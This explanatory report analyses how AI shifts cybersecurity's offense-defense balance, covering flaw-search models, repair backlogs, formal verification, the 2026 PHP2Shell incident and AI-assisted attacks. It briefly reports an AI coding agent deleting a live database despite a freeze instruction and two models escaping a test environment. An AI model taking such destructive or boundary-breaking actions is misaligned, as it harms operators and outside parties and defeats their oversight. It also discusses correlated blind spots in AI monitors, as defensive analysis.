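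Models bought from different companies may still share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the shared flaws, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by checking whether models that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. They often do, especially the more accurate ones, though mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of that pattern.

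These studies cover forecasts, test questions and code. None tests monitors against an attacker who is searching for gaps, so Ghanem only hypothesizes that AI systems that write, defend and test software will share blind spots. The evidence is still strong enough that a defender shouldn't multiply two AI monitors' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail without first testing them on the same attacks.

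Ghanem recommends combining AI with checks that work differently, such as mathematical proofs, programs that apply fixed rules, and human reviewers who reach a judgment before seeing the AI's. A program that detects memory errors doesn't share an AI model's tendencies, but it can't detect whether a payroll system gives the wrong people access. Ghanem also argues that the power to halt a system should lie outside the AI models that run it, because an attacker who has compromised a shared model may control every check that uses it.

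### Limiting the damage from a breach

Defenders can also plan for attacks that get through every layer. A hospital can put its scanners on a separate network from its email, so that an infected laptop can't reach them. It can keep paper forms so that staff can treat patients while the computers are down, and clean copies of its software to restore the computers quickly. These are forms of *containment*, which limits the damage from a breach that would otherwise be catastrophic.

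How well compartments work depends on whether a breach spreads. Suppose an attacker who breaches one compartment goes on to breach r others from it, on average. If r is below 1, a single breach in a large system eventually affects about 1/(1 − r) compartments, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the attack can spread through the whole system. A small improvement in the barriers can therefore matter a great deal if it lowers r from just above 1 to just below it. An attacker who learns from each barrier may raise r again.

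Fast recovery limited the damage in a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes. During a trial of a coding platform, an AI agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes, but the data could be restored from a snapshot. The vendor then separated development work from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

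That agent was not trying to do lasting harm. An attacker who wanted to would probably target the snapshots first, so a defender needs to keep them where a stolen account can't delete them. Recovery also works only for reversible damage. A hospital can restore deleted records, but it can't make stolen records private again or bring back patients who died while its systems were down.

Ghanem uses the same distinction to decide what AI defenders may do without asking. They could isolate a suspicious computer at once, because staff can reconnect it if the AI was wrong. Irreversible actions would need a person's approval, even if the delay gives an attacker more time.

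Dividing a network into compartments makes it less useful even when nobody attacks. Under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb, a network's value grows with the square of its size, so splitting it into two equal halves cuts its total value in half. If a breach destroys everything connected to it but harms nothing else, the split is worthwhile only when a breach is more than two-thirds likely. A much lower probability would justify the split if a breach could also harm people outside the network. In practice, defenders can often do better by cutting links that few people use, such as those between most laptops and the payroll server.

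Manual fallback needs trained people, but good automation gives them little practice. Ghanem cites Bainbridge's four-decade-old observation that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but in harder situations and with less recent experience. A hospital that wants to rely on paper forms in an emergency therefore has to spend staff time on drills.

The barrier around a compartment is also a target. The two OpenAI models mentioned earlier broke out of their test environment, and another company suffered the resulting breach.

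## What happens when attack and defense both become more capable

In the Lotto formulas, only the ratio between the two budgets matters, so doubling both leaves each side's chances unchanged. The same may not hold when AI helps both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth on both sides can favor one of them, and that the side it favors can change as the growth continues.

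A wall along half a border is worth little, because attackers can walk around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to get past. Garfinkel and Dafoe see something similar in Germany's invasion of France in the Second World War, which went around the fortifications of the Maginot Line. Cost seems to have been an important reason why France had not extended them, so the defense might have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

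The offense-defense balance can therefore change with the amount both sides spend. Some older definitions don't allow for this. Under them, an attacker that needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense must need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

### A model of software flaws

Suppose a program has N security flaws. An attacker and a defender both search for them, and each unit of effort turns up one more flaw at random until none remain. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

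min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

The number of flaws the attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender misses. Suppose there are N = 100 flaws. If both sides make an effort of 10, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender misses 90% of them, so the attacker can use nine. At 50 each, it can use 25. At 90 each, it finds 90 flaws but can use only nine, and at 100 each it can use none.

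Growth on both sides thus helps the attacker up to an effort of 50 and the defender after that. The effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw, as a share of the defender's effort, follows the same pattern. The attacker needs an effort of 1.1 against a defender at 10 (11%), 2 against a defender at 50 (4%), 10 against a defender at 90 (11%), and 100 against a defender at 99 (101%).

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to automated tools that search for flaws. All else equal, they expect better tools to help attackers at first. In the long run, the tools should help defenders if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear.

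### Gaps and saturation

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more openings. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *gap exploitation*. At high levels, the defender reaches *saturation*, where it covers nearly the whole attack surface and the attacker can find few flaws that the defender hasn't already found.

Their model of a ground invasion works the same way. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for one division per side, and the attacker has to outnumber the defender two to one at a crossing to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few crossings as it can. With one division on each side, the attacker meets a tenth of a division and gets 0.8 of its own through. It gets 1.2 through when each side has two or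 three divisions, 0.8 when each has four, and none when each has five.

Here the defender has the advantage wherever the two sides meet, so it needs only half a division at each crossing, even though a whole one would fit. It has no such advantage in the flaw model, where an unrepaired flaw is completely open.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for growth to favor offense first and defense later, though the pattern can also occur without them:

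- *Local defense superiority*: an attack achieves almost nothing on any route that the defender covers as fully as possible.
- *Defensive saturation*: with enough investment, the defender can cover every route that fully.
- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of investment, the attacker covers at least one route much better than the defender does, and probably gains something significant there.
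- *Aggregative success*: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, but something significant if it succeeds on one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Then 4% of the missiles get through, so the ship can expect 0.4 hits from 10 missiles, 4 from 100 and 40 from 1,000, even though its supply of interceptors grows in proportion to the attack. To reach saturation, the ship would have to fire enough interceptors to block every path, but they would interfere with and destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible, though far from certain, for swarms of defensive drones, which could hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers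 in turn.

### The last few flaws

The flaw model counts how many flaws the attacker can use. Under the strict weakest-link rule, the attacker needs only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't work out what follows from combining the two, but the calculation is simple. If the defender finds 99 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds all 100, one usable flaw remains and the attacker gets in. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

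| Flaws the defender finds | If the attacker finds equally many | If the attacker finds only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 50 | practically 100% | 99.9% |
| 90 | practically 100% | 67% |
| 99 | 99% | 10% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

When attack and defense improve together, the defender gets almost no benefit until it finds the last flaw. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently goes from finding 50 of them to finding 90, the average number the attacker can use falls from 25 to nine. An attacker who needs only one flaw can still break in.

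The last column is more encouraging, because if the attacker's ability stays low, a defender who goes from covering 90 flaws to covering 99 cuts the chance of a breach from 67% to 10%. Nearly full coverage therefore helps much more when something also keeps attackers weak, which is a reason to combine broad defense with prevention.

The rule is also less severe when an attack needs several flaws. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, attackers of the Firefox browser try to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with a flaw in the barrier around that code. Suppose each layer has 50 flaws, the defender misses one in each, and the attacker finds ten in each. The attacker has a 20% chance of finding the missed flaw in a given layer, but only a 4% chance of finding both.

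### When both sides find the same flaws

The model assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that overlap between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, but their tools lead them both to the same 40, and each finds its other ten at random among the remaining 60. The attacker can then expect 8.3 usable flaws instead of 25. If both sides found the same 50, the attacker would have none, even though half the flaws would still be in the program.

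Different people rarely used to find the same security flaw. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. AI tools seem to have changed this. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle Linux kernel security reports, says in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that duplicate reports now arrive daily, "something that never happened before". Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, get more than one report.

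When people keep finding the same flaws in a program, few are probably left, provided they searched independently. But if their tools have the same habits, the tools may all miss many other flaws. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, offer some evidence of such shared habits. Within a given type of bug, repeated runs of one AI model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs that human maintainers fixed.

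An attacker may gain by using a different tool from the defender's. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether cheaper models can rediscover flaws that an AI system has already found. Several models together found more of these flaws than one model did with the same total number of scans, because they did not all miss the same ones. A defender who wants to find the flaws an attacker would find should search with every tool the attacker is likely to have.

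The defender also has to find each flaw before the attacker does. In the model, a flaw that both sides find is harmless, but in practice an attacker who finds it a month earlier has a month to use it.

### New flaws and missing repairs

Real programs keep changing, and Murphy and Stone note that new features, suppliers' changes and even security repairs can introduce flaws. Suppose a program gains ten new flaws every month, and at the end of each month the defender finds and repairs 90% of those present. The number of flaws never reaches zero but settles at about 11 before each round of repairs and about one after it. If AI leads programmers to add flaws twice as fast, both figures double.

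Speed also matters, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves it out because it has only a single round of searching. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unrepaired flaws as a queue that defenders try to clear before attackers exploit them. In one example, AI makes new flaws, attacks and repairs all come four times as fast. The average number of open flaws doesn't change, but successful attacks rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, even though defenders have kept pace with attackers. If defenders don't speed up, successful attacks rise to 13.23.

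A later model suggests that keeping pace with attackers may not be enough to avoid a sudden collapse. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that defenders must discover a flaw before they can repair it, and that attackers exploiting a flaw attract others. In the model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the discovery rate and the repair capacity left after handling new flaws.

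In their example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare repair capacity is 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Doubling the abilities of both sides raises the discovery rate to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20. But it also raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55, because they recruit twice as fast and still leave at the old rate. Attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

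Each flaw suffers a finite number of exploits, but the average is infinite because a few flaws go undiscovered for so long and attract so many attackers. This result depends on attackers multiplying without end, and the average is finite in a second version of the model, where attackers lose interest in each flaw over time. The more useful lesson is that defenders can improve the wrong thing. In the example, they already have plenty of repair capacity after the doubling, but they need to discover flaws more than 2.2 times as fast as they originally did.

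A repair also protects only those who install it. In the original model, if a company installs only 80% of the available repairs, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks at 31 and falls only to 20 when both sides find every flaw. Murphy and Stone make a similar point in their main objection to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to ordinary companies, citing a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. *Trailing defenders*, organizations that adopt repairs and protective tools much later than the best-equipped ones, may even be harmed by other people's discoveries, since a published repair can show attackers where the flaw is.

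### When one side gets better tools first

Attack and defense may not improve equally. If the attacker's effort is 50 and the defender's is 10, the attacker can expect 45 usable flaws out of 100. If better tools for the defender reverse those numbers, the attacker can expect 5.

Developers can try to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners, and Mozilla used an early version to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single Firefox release. But this helps only the defenders who get access, and the head start may be short. Lbath and colleagues find that AI agents could discover and confirm real flaws without human help by October 2025, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could do so within months.

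Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that restricting access limits protective uses as well as harmful ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance between attack and defense depends partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

### If the flaws never run out

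Saturation requires an attack surface small enough for the defender to cover fully. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each side finds 1,000 of them at random, and the defender patches the ones it finds. On average, the attacker can still use 999. If both sides find twice as many, the attacker can use 1,996. As with missiles, growth in both sides' capabilities favors the attacker while plenty of flaws remain to be found.

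Spring (2023) draws on the theory of computing in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* and finds no reason to doubt that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited in practice. Spring therefore recommends distributing fixes quickly and building resilient systems over trying to find every remaining flaw. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) gives an example of code with infinitely many vulnerabilities, but a program built to make that point is weak evidence about ordinary software.

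Mozilla takes the opposite view. "The defects are finite," it writes, and AI is making it possible to find them all. Mozilla believes this because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it, and because Mozilla has seen no AI-discovered flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. But it warns that as AI takes on more of the programming, code could become too complicated for people to follow. Bugs might then grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or faster.

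The evidence on whether software runs out of flaws to find is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found flaws declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months, then asked AI agents to search the code as it had been at the start. The best run found 20.8% of them. Most of the agents' other findings seem to have been real bugs too, which suggests that many bugs were left to find. The study covers bugs of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how many security flaws remain. Still, saturation looks much more plausible for a stable program that experts watch closely than for all the software in a hospital. A hospital can bring it closer by removing programs it doesn't need.

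### Is there one offense-defense balance?

Some scholars, including Slayton in the work on Stuxnet mentioned earlier, object to the idea of a single offense-defense balance. Slayton (2017) adds in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that any assessment has to consider what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Slayton attributes most of the apparent advantage of offense to attackers' fairly simple goals and defenders' poor management. If that is right, a badly run defender could spend much more without getting any closer to saturation.

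The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives an example in which seizing half of a mountainous country costs the attacker three times what it costs the country to defend itself. Seizing all of it costs the attacker only as much as the country spends on defense, because the defenders have to spread out. The balance could also change with a different attacker, or if the defending country attacked first.

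A defense against one enemy can make it easier for another to attack. In the same essay, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out invaders. One of its neighbors has a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The neighbor loses that fear once the walls can contain the disease. Corsi and colleagues make the related point that the same AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another.

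This objection seems right, but it barely weakens the flaw model. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which they define for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Their result still holds when applied to one attack surface at a time. It doesn't support the broader claim that AI will eventually favor defenders everywhere, and they leave phishing, pathogens and terrorism to future work.

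We can still ask whether a new technology shifts a particular balance toward offense or defense, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* does without trying to settle who is ahead now. Even a clear shift toward offense need not lead to more successful attacks, because defenders can respond. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance. Predicting a large rise in assassinations would have been a mistake, because the president's guards could adapt. But a defender who is already behind may not notice the change, or may lack the resources to respond.

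If each system has its own balance between attack and defense, a strategic attacker can choose which system to attack. Defenders might reach saturation in web browsers while growth in both sides' capabilities still helps the attacker in hospital software. Someone who wanted a hospital's records would then stop looking for flaws in the browser and attack the hospital's own software.

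## Software: finding flaws quickly and repairing them everywhere

A hospital remains exposed to a flaw in its software until somebody finds the flaw, the developers write and release a repair, and the hospital installs it. These delays add up, so speeding up one stage does little good if another takes most of the time. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but it has sped up repair less and installation least.

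### Finding flaws

Finding any single flaw follows the best-shot rule, because one finder who tells the developers is enough. The US defense research agency DARPA tested how well AI could do this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven finalist teams entered systems that searched for the flaws and wrote repairs on their own.

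In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower figures for the final, 77% and 61%, because it counted 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the count to 63.

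In these totals, a flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a company that ran only the winning system would probably find fewer. But the systems were fast and inexpensive, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and costing about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of them. The contest couldn't measure how many real flaws all seven systems missed.

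The number of flaws found with AI grew quickly in 2026. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, packages of code that many programs share. Project Glasswing, the early access to Claude Mythos Preview described earlier, began in April with about 50 organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

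Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real but that only 62% were high or critical. The model is therefore much better at finding flaws than at rating their severity, and developers still need people to decide what to repair first.

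The best-shot rule applies to one flaw at a time. Making a whole program safe requires finding nearly all its flaws, and every searcher who finds new ones adds to the total.

### The queue for repairs

Within one program, writing a repair also follows the best-shot rule, since everyone can use the same good repair. But a company whose product relies on 200 open-source libraries depends on 200 different groups of developers, many of them volunteers, to write repairs. If a flaw in any one of those libraries would let an attacker in, the company faces a weakest-link problem.

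Anthropic's public record of the flaws it reports to open-source developers gives the best available picture of how repair is going. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
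| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6% to 12%. But over the same period Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for every repair, so the number awaiting repair tripled. At the average pace of those months, the developers would need nearly four years to repair the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

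The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Some developers repair flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic sends some reports without checking them first, so a few will be false alarms. Other flaws are real but too minor for anyone to fix. But the queue leaves out most of what Claude has found. By November, Claude had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

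People are the bottleneck, because somebody has to reproduce each flaw, write a report, design a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. Several developers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but the true figure may be higher if that average covers only flaws with a finished repair, because it would leave out the ones that have been waiting longest.

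Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for an outside volunteer to read a report. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for such repairs, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

The low number of repairs has attracted criticism. Five months into the project, VulnCheck (2026), a security company, counted 202 repairs among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage understates the developers' speed, because about 90% of the findings had not yet reached them. They had repaired about 8% of the findings they had received.

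Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the near absence of repairs "weird" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic's reason is that publishing a flaw before its repair would help attackers. It publishes digital fingerprints of the findings that it has reported or plans to report, 7,349 of them by November. When it later reveals one of these flaws, outsiders can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic didn't invent the finding after the fact. The fingerprints don't let anyone assess the unrevealed flaws today. The overload that developers describe seems enough to explain why so few flaws have been repaired.

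Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he were right, attackers could already find flaws just as well with those other models, and Glasswing's partners would have no head start over them.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Developers can avoid some of this queue through *formal verification*, which proves that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. A computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. This used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

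Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and then proved that the test programs would not crash on any input below a certain size.

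A proof can cover far more inputs than testing can. A ten-byte file can have about 10^24 different contents, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 38 million years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 test programs.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program checks each step. Claude could not prove a program safe while the program could still crash, so it also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured documents.

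In the model of software flaws discussed earlier, the defender must find nearly every flaw to get close to safety. A proof rules out one kind of flaw in the code it covers, without a search. An attacker then has to look at whatever the proof leaves out, which is still a great deal.

The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor, while most servers and laptops use x86. Because Claude proved facts about the finished machine code, the results don't carry over to an x86 version of the same library. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof, which Leip describes as probably the first of its kind, suggests that the x86 gap may close fairly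 soon.

A second limit, which is harder to remove, is that a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. One of the flaws in Anthropic's public record let anyone bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and gain an administrator's powers. A proof that Rocket.Chat never crashes would not have ruled out this flaw. Ruling it out would have required someone to write a correct specification of who may do what.

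Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs. Claude has proved one stronger kind of result, that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the format's published standard. This was possible because a precise standard already existed, and few hospitals have anything comparable for their own software.

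### Installing repairs

Each organization has to install a repair itself or pay someone else to do it. The weakest-link rule applies at this stage only if one unrepaired machine gives access to other machines.

Suppose a million servers run a program with a flaw, and each week half of the servers that still lack the repair install it. If attackers need 30 days to work out the flaw from the repair and build an attack, about 51,000 servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that to one day, about 906,000 are still vulnerable, about 18 times as many, even though defenders install the repair at the same rate.

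Many organizations update much more slowly than this. Murphy and Stone distinguish companies at the leading edge, which search their own and other people's software for flaws, from trailing defenders. They cite findings that only a small share of British businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks, only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. They also say that companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack, which suggests that many, deliberately or not, wait for the first breach.

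Those figures describe policies and habits. For actual repair times, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes Jen Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, as saying that health care organizations take 491 days on average to patch software. The quoted remark doesn't include how this was measured, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. If it is roughly right, finding flaws and writing repairs faster can do little for hospitals. If developers take two weeks to write a repair and a hospital takes another 491 days to install it, halving the developers' time shortens the total delay by only about 1%.

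Hospitals have reason to install updates slowly, because an update can stop a scanner from working and somebody has to test it first. AI could help with that testing, but a hospital without security staff may have nobody to run the AI or act on its results.

One option is for a single company to install repairs for many others. Murphy and Stone point out that people who use Apple devices or rent services on Google's infrastructure already benefit from those companies' spending. Installation then depends on one capable organization instead of thousands of weak ones. However, that organization becomes a shared point of failure, and most customers also run their own software, which the provider doesn't maintain.

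Defenders can also take measures that don't depend on repairing a particular flaw. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs. These are old recommendations, but they are more valuable now because they may stop or expose an attack on a flaw that no defender has found.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, a pair of flaws strained the whole process of finding and repairing software flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, recounts that researchers had suspected a weakness in PHP in 2024 but couldn't work out how anyone would exploit it.

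*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how two security teams used AI to find software flaws. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Some weeks later, Google's security team Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a Google model. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

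The researchers and the PHP developers planned to publish the details together with a repair, but word leaked first. For about two days, defenders knew of serious flaws but had no repair to install. The cybersecurity agencies of the European Union and Britain advised organizations to take systems offline. According to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026), the Dutch agency took down its own website. The BBC limited access to its sites. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off supporting services until it could install the repair safely.

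PHP's developers released emergency repairs on October 21. Many websites use WordPress, a publishing system written in PHP, but Cross notes that updating WordPress did not fix the flaws in PHP itself. An owner who saw that WordPress was up to date could easily have assumed that the site was safe.

Early reports disagreed about how much damage attackers had done. On October 22, *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws and that some very large websites said hackers had targeted them. The same day, *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) cautioned that sites had shut down as a precaution and that this did not mean anyone had hacked them.

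OpenAI presents the case as evidence that AI gives defenders time to act before criminals do, which it calls a "Defender's Window". The outcome partly supports this. Defenders found a flaw that had existed for about a decade, and PHP's developers had a repair ready about two days after news of the flaw spread.

But defenders had little margin, and they may have found the flaw first partly by luck. Two teams found it within weeks of each other. Calif says it used only generally available models and no special tools, so a skilled attacker could have done the same. Calif thinks its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, though, so an attacker would have needed that knowledge too.

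The conditions for a quick response were also unusually good, because the flaws were news around the world and most website owners could survive a day offline. A flaw in an obscure library gets no such attention, and a hospital can't switch off its patient monitors while it waits for a repair. Reports from the first few days can't rule out quiet intrusions, since an attacker who got in on October 20 might wait months before doing anything visible.

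PHP still had flaws after the emergency. On October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another bug that could let attackers run code on servers. PHP's developers did not plan an emergency repair for it.

### Systems that nobody repairs

The October release repaired four versions of PHP, 8.2 to 8.5. A website on an older version had to move to one of these to get the repair, which can mean rewriting parts of the site. Since the flaw was about a decade old, many older versions presumably have it too. The owners of servers running those versions may never repair them, and those servers will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces them or takes them offline.

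Even if an organization has repaired every newer computer, attackers can still reach its records through one forgotten server if that server has access to them. A hospital, for example, can replace such a server or cut it off from the rest of the network.

AI might make replacement less expensive by rewriting old programs, but it is hard to make sure that the new program does what the old one did, including any undocumented behavior. Proofs would help, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes how little there is to build on for COBOL, a language from 1959 that banks and governments still use. An attempt in the 1990s covered only "40% of COBOL" by its authors' account. Systems that run several processes at once are also hard to verify, and even seL4 has no proof for its multicore version.

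Developers may do better to rewrite a fairly small program than to repair it. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project also produced a new interpreter for part of the Python programming language. The interpreter is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Replacing a hospital's record system would be a much larger job, and staff would have to keep treating patients during the switch.

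### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented attacks suggest that people are leaving more of the work to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and then demand ransoms, some above $500,000. That November it described a larger operation, in which hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

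A year later, the Russian-speaking hackers whom Google described no longer needed a person to direct any stage of an intrusion. In the Swiss cases mentioned at the start, four of five attacks with AI agents succeeded. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks.

None of these sources gives a success rate for AI attacks in general. Investigators can describe only the attacks they detect, which probably include a large share of the clumsy ones. An 80% success rate in five Swiss cases is weak evidence about attacks elsewhere, because failed attempts are less likely to make the news.

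Finding a flaw is also only one part of an intrusion, and each further step can alert the defender. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of alerting the defender, the attacker finishes unnoticed only about 35% of the time. Defenders can catch an attacker even at the last step. At a bank that took part in Glasswing, somebody broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer, which Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop.

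AI weakens this protection by letting attackers try more targets and work faster. An attacker who tries 100 hospitals instead of one can expect 35 unnoticed intrusions at the same odds. Speed matters because an alarm is useful only if somebody responds before the attack is over. If the third step sets off an alarm, the defender has a week to act when each step takes a day, but only 70 minutes when each step takes ten minutes. A small hospital may struggle to respond that quickly on a Sunday night. Automatic responses can be fast enough, but they will sometimes shut down something the hospital needs.

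### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need to succeed only once and can choose their targets and timing, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor what happens on them. Lohn adds 48 further claims about the nature of cyber conflict and asks how AI would change each one. Lohn lists 44 expected effects but gives no overall verdict, calls these assessments preliminary, and considers it more useful to ask how developers and governments can shift the balance toward defense.

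In its Frontier Red Team's account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic expects powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will use them to fix bugs before releasing new code. It accepts that attackers could gain more at first and that the transition may be "tumultuous". Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest, because developers can search their code before anyone else sees it.

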